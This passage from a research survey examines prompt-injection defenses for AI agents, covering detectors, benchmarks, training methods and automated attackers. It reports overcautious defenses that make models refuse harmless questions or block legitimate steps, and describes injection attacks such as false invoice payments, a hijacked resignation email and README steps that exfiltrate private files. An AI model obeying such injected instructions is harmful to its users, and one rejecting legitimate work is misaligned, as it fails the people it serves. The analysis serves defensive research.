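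Many detectors still work this way. Some flag anything in tool output that looks like an instruction, including the supplier's legitimate request. Others look for wording typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, which a task-adjacent injection doesn't need. The small text classifier that Chang and colleagues tested had both problems. It let some rewritten attacks through and kept the agent from completing most of the users' tasks.

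### A class for legitimate instructions

*AlignSentinel* (February 2026) describes a detector that sorts tool outputs into three classes. A misaligned output contains an instruction that would override the user's task, an aligned output contains one that is consistent with the task, and a non-instruction output contains none. For example, a grammar checker's advice to a writing assistant to use simpler sentences is an aligned instruction, but an older detector might flag it.

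The detector works from the model's attention. For each token *i* in the tool output and each token *j* in the user's request, it records how strongly every attention head connects the two. This gives a list of numbers, zᵢⱼ, with one entry per head. The simpler version of the detector averages these lists over all *n* tokens of the output and all *m* tokens of the request:

z̄ = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

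A small neural network then converts z̄ into a probability for each class. A second version processes each list before averaging, so a few unusual tokens are less likely to be averaged out. Misaligned outputs tend to show weaker attention to the user's request than the other two kinds do.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the data, which covers 80 agents in eight areas such as coding, shopping and messaging. Each agent has about 200 misaligned tool outputs, 100 aligned ones and 100 without instructions. In each area, they trained on eight of the ten agents and tested on the other two. The table averages the published error rates over the eight areas, with Qwen3-8B as the agent's model. Harmless outputs include the aligned ones and those without instructions.

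| Detector | What it uses | Injections missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, second version | Attention between the output and the request | under 1% | under 1% |
| DeBERTa classifier, trained on the same data | Text of the output | 5% | 1% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention in a few selected heads | about 15% | 9% |
| DataSentinel | Whether the output disrupts a test instruction | 16% | 14% |
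| Activation-shift classifier, trained on the same data | Change in activations when the output is added | 24% | 20% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Text resembling known attacks | 89% | 0% |

A separate summary in the same study gives slightly higher but still low averages for AlignSentinel's second version, with 2% of injections missed and 1% of harmless outputs flagged.

The DeBERTa classifier (second row) was not given the user's request, yet it made almost no errors in four of the eight areas, so the injections there must have differed from the legitimate instructions in ways that were visible in the text. In one example, the user wants discount coupons for shoes and the injection proposes a resale scam. AlignSentinel may be able to judge whether an instruction fits the request, but it seldom has to on this benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the misaligned outputs to redirect the agent away from its task,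 so the error rates don't show how the detector would handle an injection that seems to serve the task.

The third class also contributed little. A two-class version of the simpler detector, trained on the same examples, flagged at most 4% of harmless outputs in any area and missed at most 3% of injections. Training on legitimate instructions probably helped more, much as harmless look-alikes improved Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

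AlignSentinel worked fairly well on attacks from another benchmark. Its second version missed at most 5% of them and flagged at most 6% of clean inputs. The researchers also optimized attacks to fool the simpler version and the agent's model at the same time. That version then missed 5–8% of attacks, up from none, but the attacks became less effective at controlling the model. Their success rate against undefended models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%.

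### Does the step serve the user's goal?

A detector can also compare each instruction with the user's request directly. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, use a language model for this. It first extracts the user's tasks from the conversation and keeps them in a list. Whenever a tool returns something, the model extracts any instructions in it, and it also examines each tool call before the agent makes it. It scores how much an instruction or call *e* contributes to each user task *t*, from 0 for nothing to 1 for an essential step, and adds up the scores:

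S(e) = Σₜ s(e, t)

The system intervenes only if S(e) is 0, when it warns the agent, reminds it of the user's tasks and stops any offending tool call. Jia and colleagues first tried a plain yes-or-no judgment, but this sometimes blocked legitimate preparatory steps, such as checking which meeting rooms are free before booking one.

The rule works best when the injected step has no apparent use. Applied to the invoice example, it would probably give these results:

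| User's request | Content of the invoice email | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the invoice | A request to pay the balance | Blocked, because paying adds nothing to a summary |
| Pay the supplier | A changed account number | Passes, unless the checker can see the account on file |
| Send the invoice to a supervisor | A claim that an outside accountant must approve it first | Passes, if the checker accepts approval as a preparatory step |
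| Summarize the invoice | A false total | Passes, because there is no instruction to score |

A request for payment and a claim about an accountant both introduce an extra step, but the claim also includes a reason that makes the step look useful. The checker allows any step that scores above 0, so an attacker only has to make the step look like it might help. In signal detection terms, the checker has a very high criterion for flagging an injection. A stricter threshold would catch more plausible injections but also block more legitimate steps.

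The instructions to the scoring model are also inconsistent. They assign 0 to a clearly unnecessary step, but the sample answer gives 0.5 to an instruction it describes as related to the conversation yet unnecessary or unrelated to the main task. With a cutoff of 0, that instruction would pass. When the user has several tasks, adding the scores makes the rule even more permissive, because an instruction has to contribute to only one of them.

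Broad requests also make injections difficult to detect. When the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Jia and colleagues treat each item as a step toward the user's goal. That is correct for the real items, but an item added by an attacker would also count as a step. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often with requests like this.

On AgentDojo, the method reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. Most of the attacks were easy to recognize because they presented unrelated demands as urgent. With the method in place, attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 6.3%, compared with at most 1.4% on other tasks. Users and attackers both often want to transfer money in banking tasks, so the checker may have found more of the attacks plausible. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern.

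Running every check raised the median conversation time from 6 seconds to 63 seconds on workplace-chat tasks with GPT-4o mini. Checking only the tool outputs had a median of 19 seconds but allowed 4.8% of attacks, compared with 1.0% for the full system.

### Tracing the instructions a model plans to follow

An instruction in an email does no harm if the agent ignores it. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, therefore try to identify the instructions that the model intends to follow. Their system, IntentGuard, has three steps:

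1. It starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that commits the model to listing the instructions it needs to follow, and has it revise the list before answering.
2. It looks for the source of each listed instruction by comparing its words with short stretches of the input.
3. If an instruction matches text in a tool output, the system either alerts the user or removes that text and runs the model again.

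An attacker may try to persuade the model to adopt an instruction halfway through its reasoning without listing it. To counter this, the prompt includes an example in which a malicious instruction is missing from the first list but appears in the revised one.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard against attacks that another language model had refined to get past it. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32B 72% of the time without a defense and 9% of the time with IntentGuard. On a set of web tasks, their success rate fell from 100% to 8.5%. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on tasks without attacks.

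However, under these attacks, the model's list omitted more than a third of the instructions it carried out. The model listed and carried out 19.3% of all the instructions in the AgentDojo test, including the user's own, and carried out another 10.9% without listing them. Many of the omitted instructions were presumably the user's, since only 9% of the attacks succeeded.

IntentGuard solves half of the false alarm problem. It should not flag a professor's homework instructions in an email if the agent is only summarizing the email. But it treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious if the model intends to follow it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require following such instructions, and argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the relevant material as trusted. However, a user who marks an email as trusted also trusts anything an attacker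 has put in it.

This method could also miss a false invoice total. The model would list the user's own instruction to summarize the invoice and then follow it using the wrong total.

### What defenses cost when instructions are useful

Many benchmarks don't show how much harm false alarms do, because their tasks rarely depend on instructions from third parties. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks, and in each one the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. For example, a shop may require the agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's inbox before completing an order. The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average.

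The researchers tested ten defenses that had done well on earlier benchmarks. The table gives the results for nine of them with GPT-4o; the tenth is a specially trained model.

| Defense | How it works | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool output | 63% | 56% | 31% |
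| Spotlighting | Marks tool output with special delimiters | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Text classifier | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | Text classifier | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | Allows only tools that seem necessary at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30% | 27% | 1% |
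| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside material | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every task. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of CaMeL and Tool Filter to their inability to plan for steps that became necessary only later.

According to Li and colleagues, two of the text classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI's, mistook helpful instructions for attacks. The agent completed none of the tasks with ProtectAI's classifier in place but 60% of the same tasks with PromptGuard 2, so task length and difficulty can't explain the gap. PromptGuard 2 raised few false alarms, but it discarded the whole tool output whenever it detected an injection. Utility under attack fell to 21% because the agent lost information it needed, and 27% of the attacks still succeeded.

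Some of the helpful instructions are hard to tell from attacks. In one email, a friend recommends a website that gives out coupons in exchange for the address linked to the user's shopping account, which out of context could easily be phishing. The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed far fewer tasks. In real use, asking might be the right response to such an email.

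AgentDyn is a better test of false alarms than of missed injections. Most of its attacks use a standard template that marks the injected demand as important, which worked in only 0.4% to 5% of cases on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks adapted to each scenario succeeded in 2.1% to 5.6% of cases. AgentDyn describes all of these attacks as weak against the latest models.

### Malicious steps in software documentation

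Installation guides consist largely of instructions, so a malicious instruction is easy to hide in them. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added malicious steps to 500 real README files, which explain how to install and use software. The steps told the agent to send a private file to an outsider, sometimes under the pretext of a backup or a company policy. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, sent the file in up to 85% of attempts.

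The researchers then checked whether existing tools could detect the altered files. They gave the language models a short prompt asking whether the file was safe. The table lists some of the detectors and the share of files each one flagged.

| Detector | Clean file | Malicious step in the file | Malicious step behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for computer code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner for prompt injections | 30% | 30% | 30% |
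| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Both scanners flagged clean files as often as malicious ones, so they could not tell the two apart. The code scanner flagged 90% of the malicious files, which would look impressive if Kao and colleagues had not also tested it on clean files.

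They conclude that no detector was reliable without raising too many false alarms. This seems too pessimistic about GPT-4o and o3, which caught 90% of the malicious steps in the file itself and flagged no clean files, although the rates are imprecise because they come in increments of 10%. The poor results for linked pages may also be a weak measure of the models' judgment, because the file contained only the link. A system that checked each page as the agent opened it might do better. The malicious steps suited an installation guide, but few programs need a copy of the user's private files, so that request gives a detector a clue that a request to pay an invoice would not.

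Kao and colleagues also tested 15 people at a European university, all of whom had used README files before. Each person reviewed three altered files and had to point out sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. None of them identified a malicious step. In just over half of the 45 reviews, they didn't comment on anything abnormal, and in 40% they commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing. In a few reviews, they said vaguely that something seemed inappropriate.

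The researchers presented the task as a check for clarity because asking people to look for security problems would have made them more suspicious than usual. The result therefore shows how easily people miss such a step when they aren't looking for it, but not how well a security reviewer would do. With only 15 participants, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also isn't clear that this was a semantic illusion, since the participants may not have known anything that contradicted the instructions.

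### Rare attacks and many alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool outputs that contain instructions, and 10 of the instructions are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and flags 2% of the legitimate ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990), so the chance that any one alarm is real is

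9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

This detector has a d′ of about 3.3, much higher than people achieve in most of the semantic illusion experiments. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate instructions, 98% of its alarms would be real. Benchmarks are often closer to this balance. For example, half of the tool outputs in AlignSentinel's data are malicious.

Raising the criterion reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more attacks. To raise only 9 false alarms, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. If its scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, its hit rate would then drop from 90% to about 58%, so it would catch about 6 attacks and miss 4. Catching 90% of attacks with so few false alarms would require a d′ of about 4.4.

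False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads seven legitimate instructions per task and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 2%, about 13% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. If the system responds to a flag by asking the user for confirmation, a false alarm takes a few seconds of their time, but if it discards the tool output, the task may become impossible.

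The 90% hit rate can also hide poor detection of task-adjacent instructions. Suppose eight of ten malicious instructions are off-topic and two are task-adjacent. A detector that catches all eight off-topic instructions and one of the task-adjacent ones has a 90% hit rate, but it misses half of the attacks that are hardest to notice. Attackers who learn this can send only task-adjacent instructions.

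### How to measure a detector

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out, and counted both kinds of error. The first two columns of figures come from the paper's results, and the last two are calculated with the formulas for d′ and the criterion.

| Guard model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions flagged | d′ | Criterion |
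|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 73.5% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96.4% | 57.7% | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.2% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TS-Guard | 74.7% | 5.6% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

AgentDoG and Qwen3-4B-Instruct are about equally good at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. AgentDoG catches most unsafe actions and Qwen3-4B-Instruct catches very few, mainly because AgentDoG flags actions on weaker evidence. TS-Guard catches fewer unsafe actions than AgentDoG but is better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

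Changing the criterion can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues trained their own guard model with a method that gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately. Compared with standard training, d′ stayed at about 1.9, but the model flagged fewer safe actions (21.6%, down from 24.7%) and caught slightly fewer unsafe ones (86.4%, down from 88.3%). When it guarded an agent on AgentDojo, utility rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

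Their training data is a step toward a fair comparison. Each unsafe action has safe alternatives that begin from the same point in the same task, so the model can't succeed just by recognizing a suspicious situation. Another set of examples uses the same tools for harmless purposes. For task-adjacent injections, a test also needs cases in which the user has authorized an action and cases in which the user hasn't authorized that same action, as in the two versions of the request for the accountant.

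Such a test would sort injections by how closely they match the task, for example by whether they share its kind of action, its subject, both, or neither. With a matched legitimate instruction for every malicious one, researchers could report hits, false alarms and d′ for each group. If d′ fell as injections came closer to the task, developers would need a better detector or more information about what the user allowed. If only the criterion shifted, a different threshold might be enough.

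The number of legitimate instructions in a test matters as much as their quality. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo, but the benchmark has only 97 user tasks, so the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 4%. To show with the same confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate instructions, researchers would need to test it on more than 3,800 of them and see no false alarms.

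## What does this mean for training models?

Developers can also train the agent to resist injections, which works well against overt, off-topic attacks. But in the two best-known methods, every instruction in the outside material used for training is an attack. A model can do well on such data by ignoring all of these instructions, or only the ones that look odd, without checking what the user authorized.

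### Ranking the sources of instructions

The first method ranks instructions by where they come from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) puts the developer's system message at the top, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it shares the goals and constraints of the higher-ranked ones. The model should ignore "misaligned" instructions, which conflict with the higher-ranked ones or are unrelated to them.

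They taught this with two kinds of examples:

- **Aligned.** A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into separate instructions. The researchers place these at different ranks and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- **Misaligned.** The researchers add a conflicting instruction at a lower rank and train the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction.

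They trained another model to write injections for web searches, rewarding it whenever the original model followed one. One injection only told the original model to include a link to a certain website in its answer, so even this early attacker sometimes left the user's task unchanged.

The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data. The model still followed most harmless instructions, but it refused more often on two tests designed to resemble attacks.

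The training data for tool outputs was stricter than Wallace and colleagues' definition of an aligned instruction. They give a web page's invitation to click for a basketball score as an example of one, but in training they treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned, a simplification they acknowledge. Their tests for excessive refusal included no legitimate embedded instructions, so they don't measure how often the trained model wrongly ignores them.

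Later versions of this training use harder examples. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions while another process kept generating new attacks. Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that models can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and penalizes severe violations more heavily.

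More levels don't solve the invoice problem, though. A request for payment has the same rank whether the user wants to pay the invoice or only wants a summary. A model that follows the ranking puts the user first, but it still has to work out whether the request serves what the user wants.

### Preferring the answer to the user

The second method trains a model on pairs of answers. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced it for single responses, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, adapted it for agents. They build each example in four steps:

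1. Take an instruction and the data it applies to, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Pick a second instruction at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data.
3. Have the original model answer each instruction separately. The recipe is the preferred answer, y⁺, and the answer about yoga is the rejected one, y⁻.
4. Train the model to make y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ when it sees the combined input, *x*.

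The training minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β controls how much a change in probability counts. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, as in the probes. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.5, and training makes the recipe four times as likely and the answer about yoga a quarter as likely, the loss falls to about 0.22.

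The table compares the two versions on Llama 3.3 70B. WASP is a set of web-browsing tasks. The optimized attack searches for text that makes this particular model comply.

| Test | No defense | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
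| Optimized attack, attack success | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed few of the user's tasks. The injection always came at the end of the data in the training examples, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning. In a comparison that changed only the injections' position, utility on AgentDojo rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. That was higher than the undefended model's utility, but this gain seems to be specific to Llama 3.3 70B, which often got stuck in loops before the training. On three other models, utility fell one or two percentage points below that of the undefended model.

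Because the second instruction is random, it will almost always be off-topic. This may explain why the same model resisted the original office attacks in the study by Chang and colleagues but not all of the rewritten ones. The training also includes no cases where the model should follow an instruction in the data. Chen and colleagues say their method offers no protection when the agent itself has to decide which part of its input to follow, as it does whenever a user gives it a document containing instructions.

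The trained model can still work with text that contains commands. When users asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. Training made it better at treating instructions as text, which helps when a user wants an invoice summarized but doesn't help the model decide whether to pay it.

### How defenses learn shortcuts

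A model in training can use any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless examples, even one that has nothing to do with authority. The problem with injections at the end of the data is one example of this.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether a trained model's behavior depends on who gives an instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on that of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it system messages that described when to refuse a request. They added a sentence telling the model to drop those limits, either in the user's message or in the developer's. Before training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. After training, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%.

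The trained model had learned to reject the sentence regardless of its source. If refusing the developer counts as a false alarm, the model's d′ is only about 0.5. Whether it should count is debatable, because the developer's message contradicted itself, but the training clearly removed a distinction the model had made before.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message always contained a task, such as checking grammar, and the user's message contained text to work on. The training made the model more resistant to attacks, but it still followed requests to check grammar that appeared in the user's message. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain tasks as instructions wherever they appeared.

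Adding swapped examples to the training data required the model to treat the same text as an instruction in one role and as data in the other. This raised its success rate from 33% to 72% against one set of hijacking attacks, and from 33% to 96% against one set of attempts to extract its system prompt.

The model then turned out to have another shortcut, trusting whatever text was closest to the beginning of the input. In one test, adding a few general sentences before the task cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time never ends, because role labels are too weak a signal. They propose strengthening the signal by leaving a large gap between the position numbers of system and user text.

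Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in SecAlign and in StruQ, an earlier method that trains a model to answer only the trusted part of its input. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each.

| Model | Training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
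| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Words that are common in attacks had a smaller effect on the trained models. Llama 3 refused 7% of harmless prompts containing these words when it had no defense, 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign refused none. Li and colleagues describe increases of 40 to 50 percentage points for both trained models and separate filters, but in their results only two filters show increases that large.

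They also report that the training lowers accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. Most of these accuracy figures are the same averages they got from the prompts with two questions, so the loss could come from where the questions appear instead of their subject.

These studies tested harmless prompts, mostly on small models, so they provide stronger evidence of false alarms than of missed attacks. Still, a model that relies on such cues is unlikely to reject a polite request in the middle of an invoice. Ye and colleagues also point out that a model that has memorized dangerous-looking uploads will treat a user's genuine request to upload a file as suspicious.

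### Attackers that learn

Handwritten attacks soon become familiar, so developers now train one model to attack another. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this works for the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
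3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, makes the attacker better at finding injections that succeed.
5. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist, then starts again with the updated agent.

The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. In the published demonstration, the user wants an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox gets the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Both tasks involve writing an email, but for different purposes, and the agent never writes the reply.

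Such a loop can produce task-adjacent injections if they succeed more often, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step that specifically targets them. OpenAI published no success rates or utility figures with the announcement, so it's unclear how much the training helped or whether it made the agent less willing to follow legitimate instructions.

An attacker that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily produce better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two earlier attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith defeated a small Qwen model on 69% of its training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded against the model 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons.

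They suggest that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. Their own attacker therefore earns an extra reward for novelty:

r = s × (1 − E)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures how well already discovered strategies explain the attack, from 0 to 1. A successful attack that only rewords a known strategy has an *E* near 1 and gets almost no extra reward.

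The agent earns its main reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injection, so it can't earn that reward by refusing everything. Before acting, it has to check whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorized. The researchers also compare how likely each word of the agent's response would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it. They reward words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it.

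The table gives attack success for an automated search that made up to 248 attempts on each of 40 AgentDojo cases. Utility is measured on tasks without attacks.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | Other trained defense | PIPETTE | Utility before and after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
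| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none added | 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, but the search still defeated it in 37 of 40 cases. PIPETTE reduced this to 4 of 40 with almost no loss of utility. But the search used a small model to write its attacks, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

PIPETTE produces more varied strategies, but it doesn't vary how closely the injection fits the user's task. Its attacker receives the malicious goal but not the user's request, so it can't tailor the injection to it. The attacker learned, for example, to present the malicious goal as an ordinary item in the agent's workflow. This only labels the goal as related to the task, and similar labels had little effect on Jev.

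The agent's second check is better suited to task-adjacent injections because it concerns authorization. It could catch an unauthorized payment, though not a false invoice total. The harmless tasks in PIPETTE's training come from AgentDyn, so the agent practiced with legitimate embedded instructions. But He and colleagues measured utility mainly on AgentDojo, where few tasks depend on such instructions.

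### Training data that makes authorization matter

The psychological experiments suggest three changes to the training data, but those experiments were done on people, and agents may respond differently.

**Developers could train agents on pairs of examples that differ only in authorization.** Capitalizing the wrong name did little to make people more sensitive to the error, but asking them what sets Moses apart from Noah seemed to help. For an agent, a legitimate instruction often differs from a malicious one only in what the user allowed. Both examples in a pair could therefore use the same email, with a user request that authorizes the step in one but not in the other.

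The arithmetic of preference training shows why this might work. Let *m* be how much the training has shifted the model toward taking the step. The loss for a pair is then

L = −log σ(m₁) − log σ(−m₂)

where the user authorized the step in the first case only. A model that looks only at the email has to shift by the same amount in both cases, so m₁ = m₂. The lowest loss it can reach is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which is where it started. Odd wording, trigger words and position in the email don't help it, because they are identical in both cases. It can improve only by using the user's request.

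The training pairs should vary in how closely the instructions fit the user's request. Authorized steps usually fit it, so a model could still succeed on many pairs by checking only whether an instruction is on topic. The invented examples below show where this shortcut fails.

| Instruction in a supplier's email | Request that authorizes it | Request that does not | Can topic alone separate them? |
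|---|---|---|---|
| Move Friday's meeting | Reschedule our meetings as the supplier asks | Summarize the invoice | Yes |
| Pay the balance | Pay the invoice | Summarize the invoice | Partly |
| Copy an accountant on the invoice | Send the invoice to anyone the supplier names | Send the invoice to my supervisor | No |

If most pairs resemble the first row, training would teach the model to trust any instruction that fits the task, which is the weakness that task-adjacent injections exploit. Pairs like the last row are the most useful because the instruction fits both requests equally well. Training still needs pairs like the easier rows so that the model keeps resisting crude attacks.

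**Training data should include a realistic share of legitimate instructions.** People catch more distorted questions when they are common, but this may only be because they become more suspicious. Training on many attacks could have the same effect on a model. In Meta-SecAlign's recipe, every example contains an injection, so the data gives the model no reason to trust any instruction in tool output.

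The share of instructions that are malicious can greatly change how many an agent should reject. In an invented example, an agent with a d′ of 2 loses 50 points for following a malicious instruction and 1 point for rejecting a legitimate one. If one instruction in a thousand is malicious, the agent does best by rejecting about 31% of malicious instructions and 0.6% of legitimate ones. If half are malicious, it does best by rejecting nearly all the malicious ones and about 83% of the legitimate ones. It distinguishes malicious from legitimate instructions equally well in both cases, but using the second criterion in the first case would make it nearly useless, because it would reject most of the legitimate instructions it received.

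Matching the real share of attacks exactly would be impractical, since 1,000 attacks might require a million legitimate instructions. Developers could train on a more even mix and correct the criterion afterwards. This is easy for a detector, which has a threshold, but an agent usually has no such setting. Chen and colleagues found that blending the weights of the original and trained models can partly substitute for one, letting developers trade some resistance for utility without retraining.

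Some experiments support parts of this proposal. The swapped examples from Wang and colleagues are the closest, since only the role of the text changes. Kale and Vishwanath's harmless look-alikes reduced false alarms, but in a probe rather than an agent. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set, Hiera-Suite, that pairs system messages with both compatible and conflicting user messages. The paper's own method gives a model two competing text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

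None of these experiments trains an agent on the same tool output both with and without the user's authorization. Li and colleagues propose training on harmless examples that resemble attacks, but note that the effect on security is unclear. An agent trained on such examples might become too trusting, much as people missed more errors after learning to associate "Adam" with "ark".

### What the laboratories report

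Published attack success rates for recent models are low. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. With that few scenarios, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. On a broader benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 in November.

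The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and an average doesn't show which ones.

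Guo and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, report that the trained GPT-5-Mini reached the maximum score on an internal set of fixed injections against agents. Chen and colleagues tested larger commercial models and found that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark of simpler instruction-following tasks, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. These models have since been replaced, but the gap suggests that resistance learned for agent tasks doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

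None of these figures separates injections that fit the user's task from unrelated ones, although *On Task, Off Track* found that near-target attacks succeeded far more often than unrelated ones against both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The laboratories also don't report how often the same models reject legitimate embedded instructions, so part of the improvement could come from models rejecting more embedded instructions of every kind.

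## What limits the damage when neither the agent nor the user notices?

Training lowers the attack success rate, but not to zero, so some developers also restrict what an agent can do after it has read an injection. These restrictions work even if nobody notices the attack. They are good at stopping steps the user didn't request, but much weaker against a wrong detail in a requested step.

### A plan made before reading anything

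Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan:

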